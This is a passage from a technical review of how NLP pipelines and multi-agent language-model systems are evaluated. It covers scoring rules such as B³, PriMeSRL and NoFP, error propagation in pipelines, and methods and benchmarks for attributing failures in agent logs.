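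B³all penalizes the extra link, but a system can raise its score by adding phrases that it links to nothing. The third output groups a, b and d exactly as the first does and adds three such phrases. Each has a precision of 1, so the score rises from 0.56 to 0.65. A team could therefore raise its score by returning every noun phrase in the document.

Cai and Strube's rule handles both cases sensibly, and they tested it on news text. They used a mention finder that produced 8,045 mentions, of which 4,674 had no gold counterpart. They removed these wrong mentions in steps of 10% and kept the right ones, which should make coreference resolution easier. B³sys rose as expected, B³all rose less, and B³0 hardly changed.

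However, B³sys gives credit for mentions the system never found, because it adds them to the output as correct single-mention chains. Under Cai and Strube's algorithm, a system that returned nothing would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3 in this example, for an F1 of 0.50, compared with zero under the unmodified formula.

Pradhan and colleagues argue that altering the output or the gold annotation is unnecessary and open to abuse, since the original formula works on any set of mentions. When they rescored the 2011 and 2012 shared tasks with it, the B³ scores dropped considerably, partly because systems no longer got credit for the added chains. (One of their illustrations is wrong. They write that precision falls from 0.444 to 0.333 if the system adds {c} to the first output. Their formula gives 0.583, because c is a gold mention. The figure of 0.333 would be right for a mention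 that is not.)

The unmodified formula is the hardest of the five to game, but its scores depend on which mentions the annotators marked. In the shared tasks' data, they marked only mentions that corefer with something. If i, j and k corefer with nothing else in the document, the third output correctly leaves them unlinked but still loses a third of its score. A team can avoid the penalty by deleting unlinked mentions before scoring, so the score partly reflects whether the team knew to delete them.

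### Making later decisions depend on earlier ones

After matching the units, the evaluator must still decide how much credit to give for a right decision that rests on a wrong one. The Strict score in relation extraction gives none, since it requires correct entities. The CoNLL 2018 organizers added two scores of this kind for parsing. MLAS counts a word only if its link, part of speech, grammatical features and attached function words are all right. BLEX requires the right link and the right dictionary form. HIT-SCIR won on LAS but came sixth on MLAS. UDPipe Future won on MLAS, and TurkuNLP won on BLEX.

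In semantic role labeling, the usual scores were more lenient. A labeler also has to choose the sense of each verb or other predicate, which determines what the role names mean. A0 is the buyer if the verb is "buy" and the seller if it is "sell". But the CoNLL 2009 scoring program scores the arguments separately from the sense, and it checks only the number of the sense.

*PriMeSRL-Eval* (Jindal, Rademaker and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. In "Yesterday, John bought a car", the right sense is buy.01. A system that chooses sell.01 still gets full marks for all three arguments, and for the sense too, because both sense numbers are 01. In real output, one system gave "overheat" the sense soothe.01, and the scoring program counted it as correct.

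The PriMeSRL score treats a sense as correct only if both the verb and its sense number are right. Core roles such as A0 and A1 count only if the sense is correct. Times and places count regardless, since "yesterday" has the same role whether John bought or sold. The system that chose sell.01 would get credit for one argument out of three.

The table gives argument F1 on text unlike the training data. Each system is named after its paper's first author, and Blloshmi has two systems.

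| System | CoNLL 2009 program | PriMeSRL |
|---|---|---|
| Jindal | 83.0 | 74.1 |
| Blloshmi (flat) | 83.0 | 76.9 |
| Conia | 81.9 | 72.5 |
| Blloshmi (nested) | 79.1 | 72.7 |

Blloshmi's flat version goes from a tie for first place to a lead of 2.8 points, and Conia's 2.8-point lead over the nested version disappears. On text similar to the training data, only two systems change order, and they are within 0.1 points of each other under both scores. Even these results are not fully end to end, because every system received the gold positions of the predicates.

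PriMeSRL counts an A0 as wrong whenever the sense is wrong, even if the system labeled the argument without using the sense, so the drop of six to nine points doesn't measure error propagation. Its score measures how much of the output someone could rely on. Jindal and colleagues accept that the separate scores are still useful for improving each step.

An event extractor can get most arguments right and still return few usable events. *Revisiting the Evaluation of End-to-end Event Extraction* (Zheng, Cao et al., 2021) gives the example of a shareholder, David, whose 36,000 shares are frozen until September 9, later extended to December 9. A system that returns September 9 gets two of the three arguments right, but anyone who acted on the event would have the wrong date.

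Two proposed scores, NoFP and NoFPFN, evaluate each event as a whole. Under NoFP, an event with any wrong argument is a false positive, while an event with missing arguments but no wrong ones gets partial credit. Under NoFPFN, an event counts only if it is complete and entirely correct.

| System's output | Argument F1 | NoFP | NoFPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both events, one wrong date | 83.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
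| Both events, both dates left blank | 80.0 | 80.0 | 0.0 |
| One complete event, the other missing | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Each output is best under one of the scores. A trader using the events would probably prefer blanks to wrong dates, while someone filling a database that allows no blanks would want the complete event.

On a large set of Chinese financial documents, the system that Zheng and colleagues tested scored 76.6 on argument F1 but only 56.1 under NoFP and 36.1 under NoFPFN. The drop varied by event type. On argument F1, the system did slightly better on share freezes than on reductions in shareholdings (71.9 against 70.0), but under NoFP it did clearly worse on freezes (47.9 against 54.3). Some of the loss came from training the system for a different goal. When the researchers used the event-level scores as the training reward, NoFP rose to 61.1 and NoFPFN to 40.2.

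### Judging a parser by the applications that use it

Parses are mostly used as input to other applications. Extrinsic evaluation judges a component by how well an application works with its output. *The 2018 Shared Task on Extrinsic Parser Evaluation* (Fares, Oepen and colleagues, 2018) evaluated parsers from the CoNLL 2018 competition this way for English, using three applications. One extracts events from biomedical text, another works out which words a negation such as "not" applies to, and the third finds expressions of opinion and the people who hold those opinions. The organizers retrained each application on the output of each parser.

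The table gives F1 for the applications. For opinion analysis, it covers only the task of finding the opinion holder.

| Parser | LAS, English | Events | Negation | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICS-PAS | 83.0 | 49.4 | 56.7 | 60.6 |
| TurkuNLP | 82.4 | 46.8 | 59.7 | 61.1 |
| UDPipe-Future | 81.6 | 49.7 | 58.5 | 60.5 |
| Uppsala | 81.4 | 49.7 | 53.7 | 63.1 |
| Baseline | 76.3 | 45.5 | 57.5 | 58.7 |
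| ArmParser | 60.5 | 45.4 | 59.7 | 55.6 |

The organizers average the three columns to get a parser's overall score. The opinion application received gold opinion expressions, and the negation application received gold negation words.

UDPipe-Future had the highest average in the competition, 56.2, but wasn't the best parser for any of the three applications. Uppsala was the best for opinions but the worst for negation. Fares and colleagues suspect it did badly on negation because it doesn't predict fine-grained part-of-speech tags, which the negation application seems to depend on.

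ArmParser tied for first place on negation despite its very low LAS, but this result is an artifact of how its output was scored. ArmParser split the 1,089 test sentences into more than 2,000 pieces, and the scoring program shortened the gold annotation to fit them, which made the task easier.

Large differences in parsing accuracy led to only small differences in the applications' scores. ICS-PAS beat the baseline by 6.7 points in LAS but by only 1.7 points on average across the three applications. The retraining may explain some of this, since an application can learn to rely less on a poor parser. The applications also use the words and tags directly, so measuring how much they depend on the parse would require running them without one.

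Fares and colleagues then compared how the scores rank the nine parsers whose results were fully comparable. A rank correlation of 1 means two scores put the parsers in the same order. The correlation with the overall application ranking was 0.67 for LAS and 0.88 for MLAS, which suggests that a score requiring several decisions to be right at once may be a better guide to usefulness. With only nine parsers, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and the difference between 0.67 and 0.88 could easily be due to chance. For negation alone, the correlation with LAS was 0.05.

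One entry suggests that the training text may matter more than a few points of LAS. The UniMelb team had accidentally trained its parser on newspaper and biomedical treebanks that the rules didn't allow. The organizers excluded the entry from the ranking, but its average score was 59.1, almost three points above the winner's, and its largest lead was on biomedical events.

An extrinsic score applies only to the application that produced it, but it is still the most direct evidence for choosing a parser for that application.

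### Systems without separate stages

End-to-end scores are the only way to compare a pipeline with a model that does the whole job in one pass, but they can't show why one is better.

*GenIE* (Josifoski, De Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares the system of the same name with a four-stage pipeline on the task of turning sentences into triples of subject, relation and object, with every entity and relation taken from the public database Wikidata. GenIE writes the triples directly, under constraints that allow only valid names. The pipeline finds the entity mentions, links each to a Wikidata entry, predicts a relation for every pair and then checks whether the text supports each triple.

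| Training data | Test data | Pipeline (F1) | GenIE (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-NRE | Wiki-NRE | 60.1 | 88.2 |
| REBEL | REBEL | 42.5 | 68.9 |
| REBEL | Wiki-NRE | 55.9 | 39.5 |

GenIE leads by more than 26 points when the training and test data come from the same source. Some of that lead surely comes from error propagation in the pipeline, because the mention finder completely missed an entity in 18% of the gold triples and no later stage could recover those. But the researchers used ready-made models for the first two stages and didn't train them on these data sets, while they trained GenIE on the whole task. A pipeline with a retrained mention finder would have been a fairer comparison.

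The last row also counts against a simple explanation. When both systems were trained on REBEL and tested on Wiki-NRE, the pipeline won by 16 points. GenIE still found more of the gold triples (67% against 62%), but only 28% of its triples were correct, compared with 51% for the pipeline. GenIE may have returned kinds of triples that Wiki-NRE's annotation leaves out.

To see what kind of errors GenIE made, Josifoski and colleagues paired each gold triple with the most similar triple in GenIE's output and noted whether the entities, the relation or both differed. This comparison describes the final errors, but it can't show which error led to another inside the model.

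### Cascades and direct models in speech translation

Speech translation has a longer history of such comparisons. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) cites Bentivogli and colleagues (2021) for the traditional division between cascades, which transcribe the speech and then translate the transcript, and direct models, which translate directly from the audio. Early work suggested that direct models could reduce error propagation and match or beat cascades. In recent rounds of IWSLT, a series of evaluation campaigns, cascades were ahead again, especially those that combined a strong recognizer with a strong language model.

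Speech language models are a newer alternative in which a general language model takes audio as input. Papi and colleagues compared six of them with 12 cascades and four direct models on 16 benchmarks, including noisy, accented and hesitant speech. Cascades were the most reliable overall, although the most recent speech language models matched or beat them in various settings. Direct models without a language model did worse than both, so having a language model somewhere in the system seems to matter more than avoiding the transcript. The study covers only models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, so its results may not hold for the largest current ones.

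Mismatched units are also a problem for recordings of whole talks, where a system's output doesn't divide into the same segments as the reference translation. Papi and colleagues had to resegment the output and align it before scoring it. Most of their benchmarks had no reference translations, so for the main scores they used models that estimate translation quality without them, and gave the worst possible score to output in the wrong language.

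A comparison of whole systems also mixes the effect of the design with the quality of the parts. *Ti-Audio* (2026) presents a speech language model for Tibetan that scored 22.05 on speech translation and beat the cascades in the test. The paper takes this as a sign that the model reduces error propagation. But the model was also better than most of its rivals at translating written Tibetan, where no transcription errors can occur, so some of its lead on speech may come from better translation. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash was ahead of Ti-Audio on written text but well behind it on speech.

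*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing speech language models with cascades that use the same underlying language model. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its cascade, as if it were transcribing the speech internally and then working from the text, but Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its cascade. In background noise the cascades did better, the reverse of what Jung and Choi found in their Korean question-answering test. The two studies used different models and tasks, so neither result settles whether avoiding the transcript helps in noise. The speech models also kept information about the manner of speaking, which a transcript loses, but failed to use it.

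Even a single model can either translate speech directly or transcribe it first. Transcribing first has usually worked better, but *Revisiting Direct Speech-to-Text Translation with Speech LLMs* (2025) found that direct translation improved more steadily as speech-translation training data increased. A translation pipeline produced that data, so a direct model may still learn some of the pipeline's errors.

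### Equal scores, opposite repairs

Two systems with the same end-to-end score can have different faults. This can happen, for example, with two pipelines in which the stages err independently and the later stage never recovers from an upstream error.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Downstream accuracy on correct input | 60% | 90% |
| End-to-end accuracy | 54% | 54% |
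| End-to-end accuracy with a perfect upstream stage | 60% | 90% |
| End-to-end accuracy with a perfect downstream stage | 90% | 60% |

A team that spent a year on the upstream stage could gain at most 6 points with System A and 36 with System B.

The CoNLL 2018 results contain a similar pair. The best LAS was 30.1 on Naija, a pidgin spoken in Nigeria, and 28.3 on the older Japanese texts. At least one system segmented the Naija text almost perfectly, with a word F1 of 99.7, so better segmentation could hardly have raised its LAS. On the Japanese texts, no system had a word F1 above 75.7. If the mismatches fell at random, even a perfect parser using the best segmentation would have got only about 57% of the relations right. Running each parser on gold words would show how much of the remaining loss comes from the parsing itself.

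## Tracing errors in the records of running systems

An end-to-end score shows that a system failed on an item but not where it went wrong. If the system saves each stage's input and output, someone can examine these records for the items it got wrong and look for the stage responsible. This evidence is easy to collect and comes from real inputs and real errors. But it is observational, since nobody has changed an input to see what happens, so a stage that often errs before a failure may not have caused it.

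### Counting first errors

The simplest procedure has four steps:

1. Save every stage's input and output for every item.
2. Select the items with a wrong final output.
3. Check the stage outputs in order, against gold labels or by hand, until one is wrong.
4. Count how often each stage was the first to err.

Caselli, Vossen and colleagues (2015), in *When it's all piling up*, traced errors through a pipeline with many components that builds timelines of events from several documents. This task requires entity and event detection, coreference resolution and semantic role labeling, all of which depend on lower-level analysis. The researchers found that every one of these subtasks was still performed too poorly for such a complex job, and that the standard techniques included too little semantics and inference. A count of first errors can't reveal the lack of inference, because a stage that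 doesn't exist has no output to check.

Several of the same researchers had entered a timeline system in a competition. *SPINOZA VU* (Caselli, Fokkens and colleagues, 2015) attributes the system's poor results mainly to error propagation and reports that the module interpreting the pipeline's output worked correctly. That may well be true, but the module may also have looked good because earlier components had already lost the difficult events.

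First-error counts also favor the later stages, because they attribute each failure only to the first stage that made a mistake, even if a later stage would have failed on that item too. For the Swedish translator, such a count attributes the errors in all 212 misrecognized utterances to speech recognition, including the 77 that would have failed at the next stage anyway.

### What a raw contrast contains

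Researchers can also use logs to compare a stage's error rate after correct upstream output with its error rate after faulty upstream output. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a pipeline of language models that processes peer reviews of machine-learning papers. The pipeline splits reviews into single opinions, assigns each to one or more of 23 categories, and finds opinions that the reviewed paper's authors dispute. A model then uses the meta-review, which summarizes the reviews and discussion, to decide who was right. Doctoral students checked the results for 50 papers. The error rates are weighted by word count.

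| Upstream output | Share of review words | Error rate of the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.01% | 31.41% |
| Imperfect | 10.99% | 47.45% |

The 16-point difference may not all be damage done by wrong categories. In the earlier notation for the input gap, *r* = 0.686 and *s* = 0.526, but the log does not include *h*, the accuracy on the faulty items after correction. Without *h*, the log cannot show how much of the raw contrast, *r* − *s*, is shared difficulty (*r* − *h*) and how much is propagation (*h* − *s*). All three rows below fit the log equally well.

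| Assumed *h* | Shared difficulty | Propagation | Fall in overall error with perfect categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.686 | 0 | 0.160 | 1.8 points |
| 0.606 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.9 points |
| 0.526 | 0.160 | 0 | 0 points |

Even the largest possible gain in this table is small, because upstream faults are rare. Only 15.73% of the words in wrong decisions came from items with an upstream fault, and this percentage overstates the harm, since many of those decisions would have been wrong anyway. If propagation caused the whole difference in error rate between items with and without faults, perfect categories would lower the overall error rate from 33.2% to 31.4%, removing about 5% of the errors. The gain could be larger only if the items with faults were easier than the others.

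Deng and colleagues attribute part of the contrast to difficult papers. They cite the fact that the pipeline got every decision right for 48% of papers and every decision wrong for 18%, while only 12% of papers had 40% to 60% of their decisions correct. This is suggestive, but a paper with only one or two disputed opinions will often have all its decisions right or all wrong by chance. The difference in accuracy between accepted papers (79.76%) and rejected ones (50.03%) is stronger evidence that the paper matters. Neither result gives a value for *h*; measuring it would require a rerun with corrected categories.

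### A strict rule for cascade errors

Someone who reads a log can apply a stricter test than whether something upstream was wrong. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongDS-Bench*, had language models analyze data in long sessions, with 2,225 requests across 68 tasks. Later requests build on earlier results, so a model that selects the wrong customers early on may go on to compute their average spending correctly and still give a wrong answer. The annotation rules call this a cascade error only if three conditions hold:

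- The model made no obvious new mistake on the current request.
- It actually used a wrong result from an earlier request.
- With that result corrected, its answer would probably have been right or close to right.

To label an error as a cascade, the annotator has to name the request that the wrong result came from, and an earlier wrong answer alone is explicitly not enough. If the model also made a new mistake, that mistake is the primary error and the cascade is secondary. If the right earlier result was available and the model picked another one, the error is classed as state management instead. These rules exclude many answers that would have been wrong anyway, which a raw contrast counts as propagation.

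Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, applied the rules to 3,207 wrong answers from five models. Cascade errors, state management errors and memory lapses together made up 52% to 69% of failures, depending on the model, and cascade errors were the most common of the three. Human annotators agreed with Codex's labels on 81.5% of 200 cases when they could not see the labels, and on 89% of another 200 when they could. The lower figure is the better guide to reliability, because people who see a plausible label may simply accept it.

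The rule still relies on a prediction, because nobody reran the requests with corrected results. But it gives much better evidence of propagation than the sessions' overall decline. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 points from the first tenth of a session to the last, but that may be partly because later requests are harder.

### The decisive error

Errors are harder to trace in systems of several language-model agents. The agents repeat steps, send work back and correct one another, so there may be no fixed order of stages. Researchers usually look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

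*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states this formally. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Step *t* is a candidate if correcting agent *i*'s action at that step would give *Z* = 0. The decisive error is the earliest candidate.

In this invented example, a user asks when Ada Moreno left Norvex and gets the wrong date:

| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting it reverse the failure? |
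|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searcher | Misspells "Norvex" and finds nothing | No |
| 2 | Searcher | Corrects the spelling and finds an article | No mistake |
| 3 | Reader | Takes the article's publication date for the date she left | Yes |
| 4 | Checker | Approves the date without rereading the article | Yes |
| 5 | Writer | Reports the date it received | No mistake |

A first-error count would attribute the failure to the misspelling, which did no harm. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DCFA* that automatic methods often make the same mistake by stopping at small deviations that the system later repairs.

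The decisive error is at step 3, but the checker could have recovered from it. Improving the checker might even be more useful than preventing the error at step 3, since a better checker could also catch other agents' mistakes. The definition identifies where the failure began, which is not always the best place to prevent it.

This definition works less well when several errors combine. If three agents vote and two are wrong, correcting either one reverses the result, so whichever acted first counts as the decisive error. If an answer needs two dates and both are wrong, correcting one is not enough, so no step qualifies. For such cases, *DCFA* defines the decisive error as the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This requires a score with partial credit, because neither correction alone would change a right-or-wrong score.

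*DCFA* therefore measures how close the outcome is in meaning to the right answer. It corrects all the steps up to a certain point together and has a language model estimate what would follow. This can handle errors that must be corrected together, but the answer would become fully right only when the correction reached the last of those errors, so the method may favor a later error over an earlier one.

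Sometimes it is debatable which agent made the mistake. Wang, Wu and colleagues describe a task with the constraint "5-minute walk". The agent in charge noted the constraint at step 14, the web-browsing agent overlooked it at step 16, and the failure became visible at step 19. One could blame the agent in charge for not passing the constraint on clearly, or the browsing agent for ignoring it.

### The Who&When benchmark

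*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the standard benchmark for automatic error attribution. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, annotated with the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step. A method must identify both from the log.

The best accuracy in the original paper was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Reasoning models such as OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not good enough for practical use either. Naming the agent is easier partly because a log usually has far fewer agents than steps. According to *DCFA*, step accuracy also fell with log length, from an average of around 15% on logs of 10 steps to almost zero on logs of nearly 100.

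Later methods differ mainly in whether they supplement a plain reading of the log with statistics over many runs, a map of how the steps depend on each other, or reruns with a correction.

### Statistics over many runs

Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, point out that the first component seen to fail may not be the source, because an earlier error may have slipped past an incomplete check. Their method looks for components that misbehave often when the system fails, and it needs no gold labels:

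1. Run the system on an input and record every component's output.
2. Change the input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as adding fog to a photograph, and run the system again.
3. Check each component's two outputs against a rule. A classifier, for example, should give the same label both times.
4. Count the run as a system failure if any component breaks its rule.
5. For each component, calculate the share of failed runs in which it broke its rule. A component that ran only once out of the two times also counts as deviating.
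6. Divide each share by the sum of all the shares to get the component's portion of the blame.

The method's weakness is that a component can break its rule because its input changed. Suppose an object detector breaks its rule in 80 of 100 failed runs, and the classifier after it does so in 60. In 50 of those 60 runs, the classifier breaks its rule only because the detector sent it a different part of the image. The method assigns 57% of the blame to the detector and 43% to the classifier. Leaving out the 50 cases that the detector caused would change the shares to 89% and 11%.

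Chowdhury and D'Souza state that their scores are correlations. They tested the method on image and text-recognition systems, not on language-model agents. On a railway inspection system, the object detector had the highest score under all ten kinds of image damage they report. The ranking of the scores is informative, but their sizes are hard to interpret because the definition requires them to add up to 1 and the published scores do not.

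In a check on three image classifiers that work side by side, the method's accuracy estimates were within two percentage points of the true figures. It identified the paper's own small network as the least accurate, though VGG16 was less accurate by 0.16 points. The classifiers do not use one another's output, so this check could not test whether the method handles error propagation.

### A graph of causes

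The method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, called CHIEF, tries to separate an agent's own mistakes from those it inherited. Language models do most of the work:

1. Divide the log into subtasks, and summarize what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained.
2. Link the subtasks, agents and steps that depend on one another, recording which data passed between steps.
3. For each subtask, write down its goal, what it needs from earlier work, the key evidence and the conditions for success.
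4. Go backwards from the last subtask, mark those that missed their conditions, and narrow the search to suspicious agents and steps within them.
5. For each suspicious step, ask whether an earlier deviation explains it. If nothing earlier does, the step itself is at fault.
6. Otherwise, follow the links back to the source. If agents are stuck in a loop, blame the planner if it keeps giving the same failing instruction, and the agent carrying out the plan if it keeps failing despite new instructions. If bad data is the problem, blame the step where valid input first became a wrong result.
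7. Discard any error that the system later corrected.

The last step deals with harmless first errors such as the misspelled search. On Who&When, CHIEF identified the right agent in 77.59% of the logs from hand-crafted systems and 76.80% of the logs from automatically generated systems. It identified the right step in 29.31% and 52.00%, respectively. CHIEF never reruns the task, so its judgments about what would have happened are still a model's inferences from the log.

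In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) shorten long logs with a filter called DuoTrace. They train a small model on successful runs, use it to pick the 20% of steps that look most unusual, and give a language model only those steps and their immediate neighbors. They also tested CORRECT, an existing attribution method based on a language model, and FAMAS, a statistical method that replays each task repeatedly. The table gives accuracy in percent. The CHIEF row comes from the CHIEF paper, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

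| Method | Agent, all logs | Step, all logs | Step, hand-crafted systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.6 | 16.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5 with DuoTrace | 62.5 | 29.9 | 22.4 |
| FAMAS | 57.6 | 29.3 | 41.4 |
| CORRECT | 62.5 | 41.9 | 20.7 |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 72.3 | 50.0 | 31.0 |
| CHIEF | about 77 | about 45 | 29.3 |

Step accuracy has more than tripled since the original paper, but the best overall method still identifies the wrong step half the time. FAMAS, the only method in the table that replays the task, has the best result on the hand-crafted systems, whose logs are longer and more complex. There are only 58 such logs, so its lead over CORRECT with DuoTrace is just six cases. Newer models may do better, since GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-plus (which CORRECT used in these tests) are no longer the strongest available.

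At this level, attribution is useful for deciding which part of a log to read first. It is riskier to conclude from the combined results that one agent causes most failures, because a method biased toward the most visible mistakes will have that bias in every log.

### Rerunning from a corrected step

The most direct way to test whether an error mattered is to correct it and let the system continue. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, do this to find out which kinds of error lead to which others. They start from logs in which annotators have marked several errors:

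1. Find pairs of error types, A and B, where A usually comes before B and B is more common in logs that contain A.
2. Remove links that other links already explain.
3. For each remaining pair, take logs in which A came before B and have a language model rewrite the step to remove A.
4. Check with a language model that A is gone, and discard the log if it is not.
5. Continue the run from the corrected step, keeping all tool outputs as they were.
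6. Have a language model judge whether B still occurs. The estimated effect of A on B is the average fall in B's occurrence.

One link that passed this test was between formatting errors and later failures in handling context. Correcting the formatting reduced those failures, an effect that the order of events alone could not have shown.

Keeping the tool outputs fixed saves the work of calling the tools again and isolates the effect on the agents' reasoning. But if the correction changes a search query, the agents still receive the results of the old query. The test therefore misses errors that spread through tools, which could be the most important ones in a retrieval pipeline.

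EDGE also uses its links to find errors in logs. A language model first lists the errors it finds, then a second pass uses the links to look for others. On TRAIL, a set of annotated agent logs, this raised GPT-oss-120B's F1 for naming error types from 25.8 to 37.2 on general assistant tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 33.5 to 42.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 37.1 to 30.3.

The researchers had built the links partly from the test logs. When they rebuilt the links without those logs, F1 still rose in all four comparisons, by 1.9 to 12.4 points. Finding where an error occurred remained much harder. On TRAIL's software tasks, no model in the main results correctly named both the type and the location more than about 2% of the time.

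### Chance in reruns

A language model can give different outputs for the same input, so a rerun may succeed for reasons unrelated to the correction. Searching for the earliest decisive error makes this problem worse. Suppose 10% of reruns succeed with nothing corrected, the real decisive error is at step 11, and an evaluator corrects each step in turn, rerunning the task once after each correction. If the reruns are independent, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one of the first ten steps will seem decisive, in which case the evaluator will blame the earliest such step.

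Investigators can estimate a correction's effect by rerunning the task from the same step, several times with the correction and several times without it, and comparing the success rates. If 16 of 20 runs succeed with the correction and 6 of 20 without it, the estimated improvement is 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 27.

EDGE's formula does not compare corrected runs with uncorrected ones. Every log it uses for a pair of errors contains both, so chance can remove the later error but never add it. If the later error disappears from 40% of the corrected runs but would also disappear from 25% of runs with no correction, the correction accounts for only 15 of the estimated 40 percentage points.

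An experiment in *LongDS-Bench* has a similar problem. Partway through each task, Xu and colleagues cleared GPT-5.4's coding environment, including all variables and saved results, but let the model keep the conversation. Accuracy rose slightly on tasks where the model had originally done badly after that point and fell substantially on tasks where it had done well. They suggest that clearing the environment removes both wrong results that would have spread and correct ones that the model needed.

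This explanation is plausible, but Xu and colleagues grouped the tasks by the same original scores they then compared with the new ones. If luck made a task's original score unusually high or low, a second attempt will tend to score closer to the model's average on that task. Some of the pattern would therefore appear even if nobody had cleared anything. They had run GPT-5.4 on the benchmark three times for another test, so comparing two of those ordinary runs in the same way would show how much of the pattern is due to chance.
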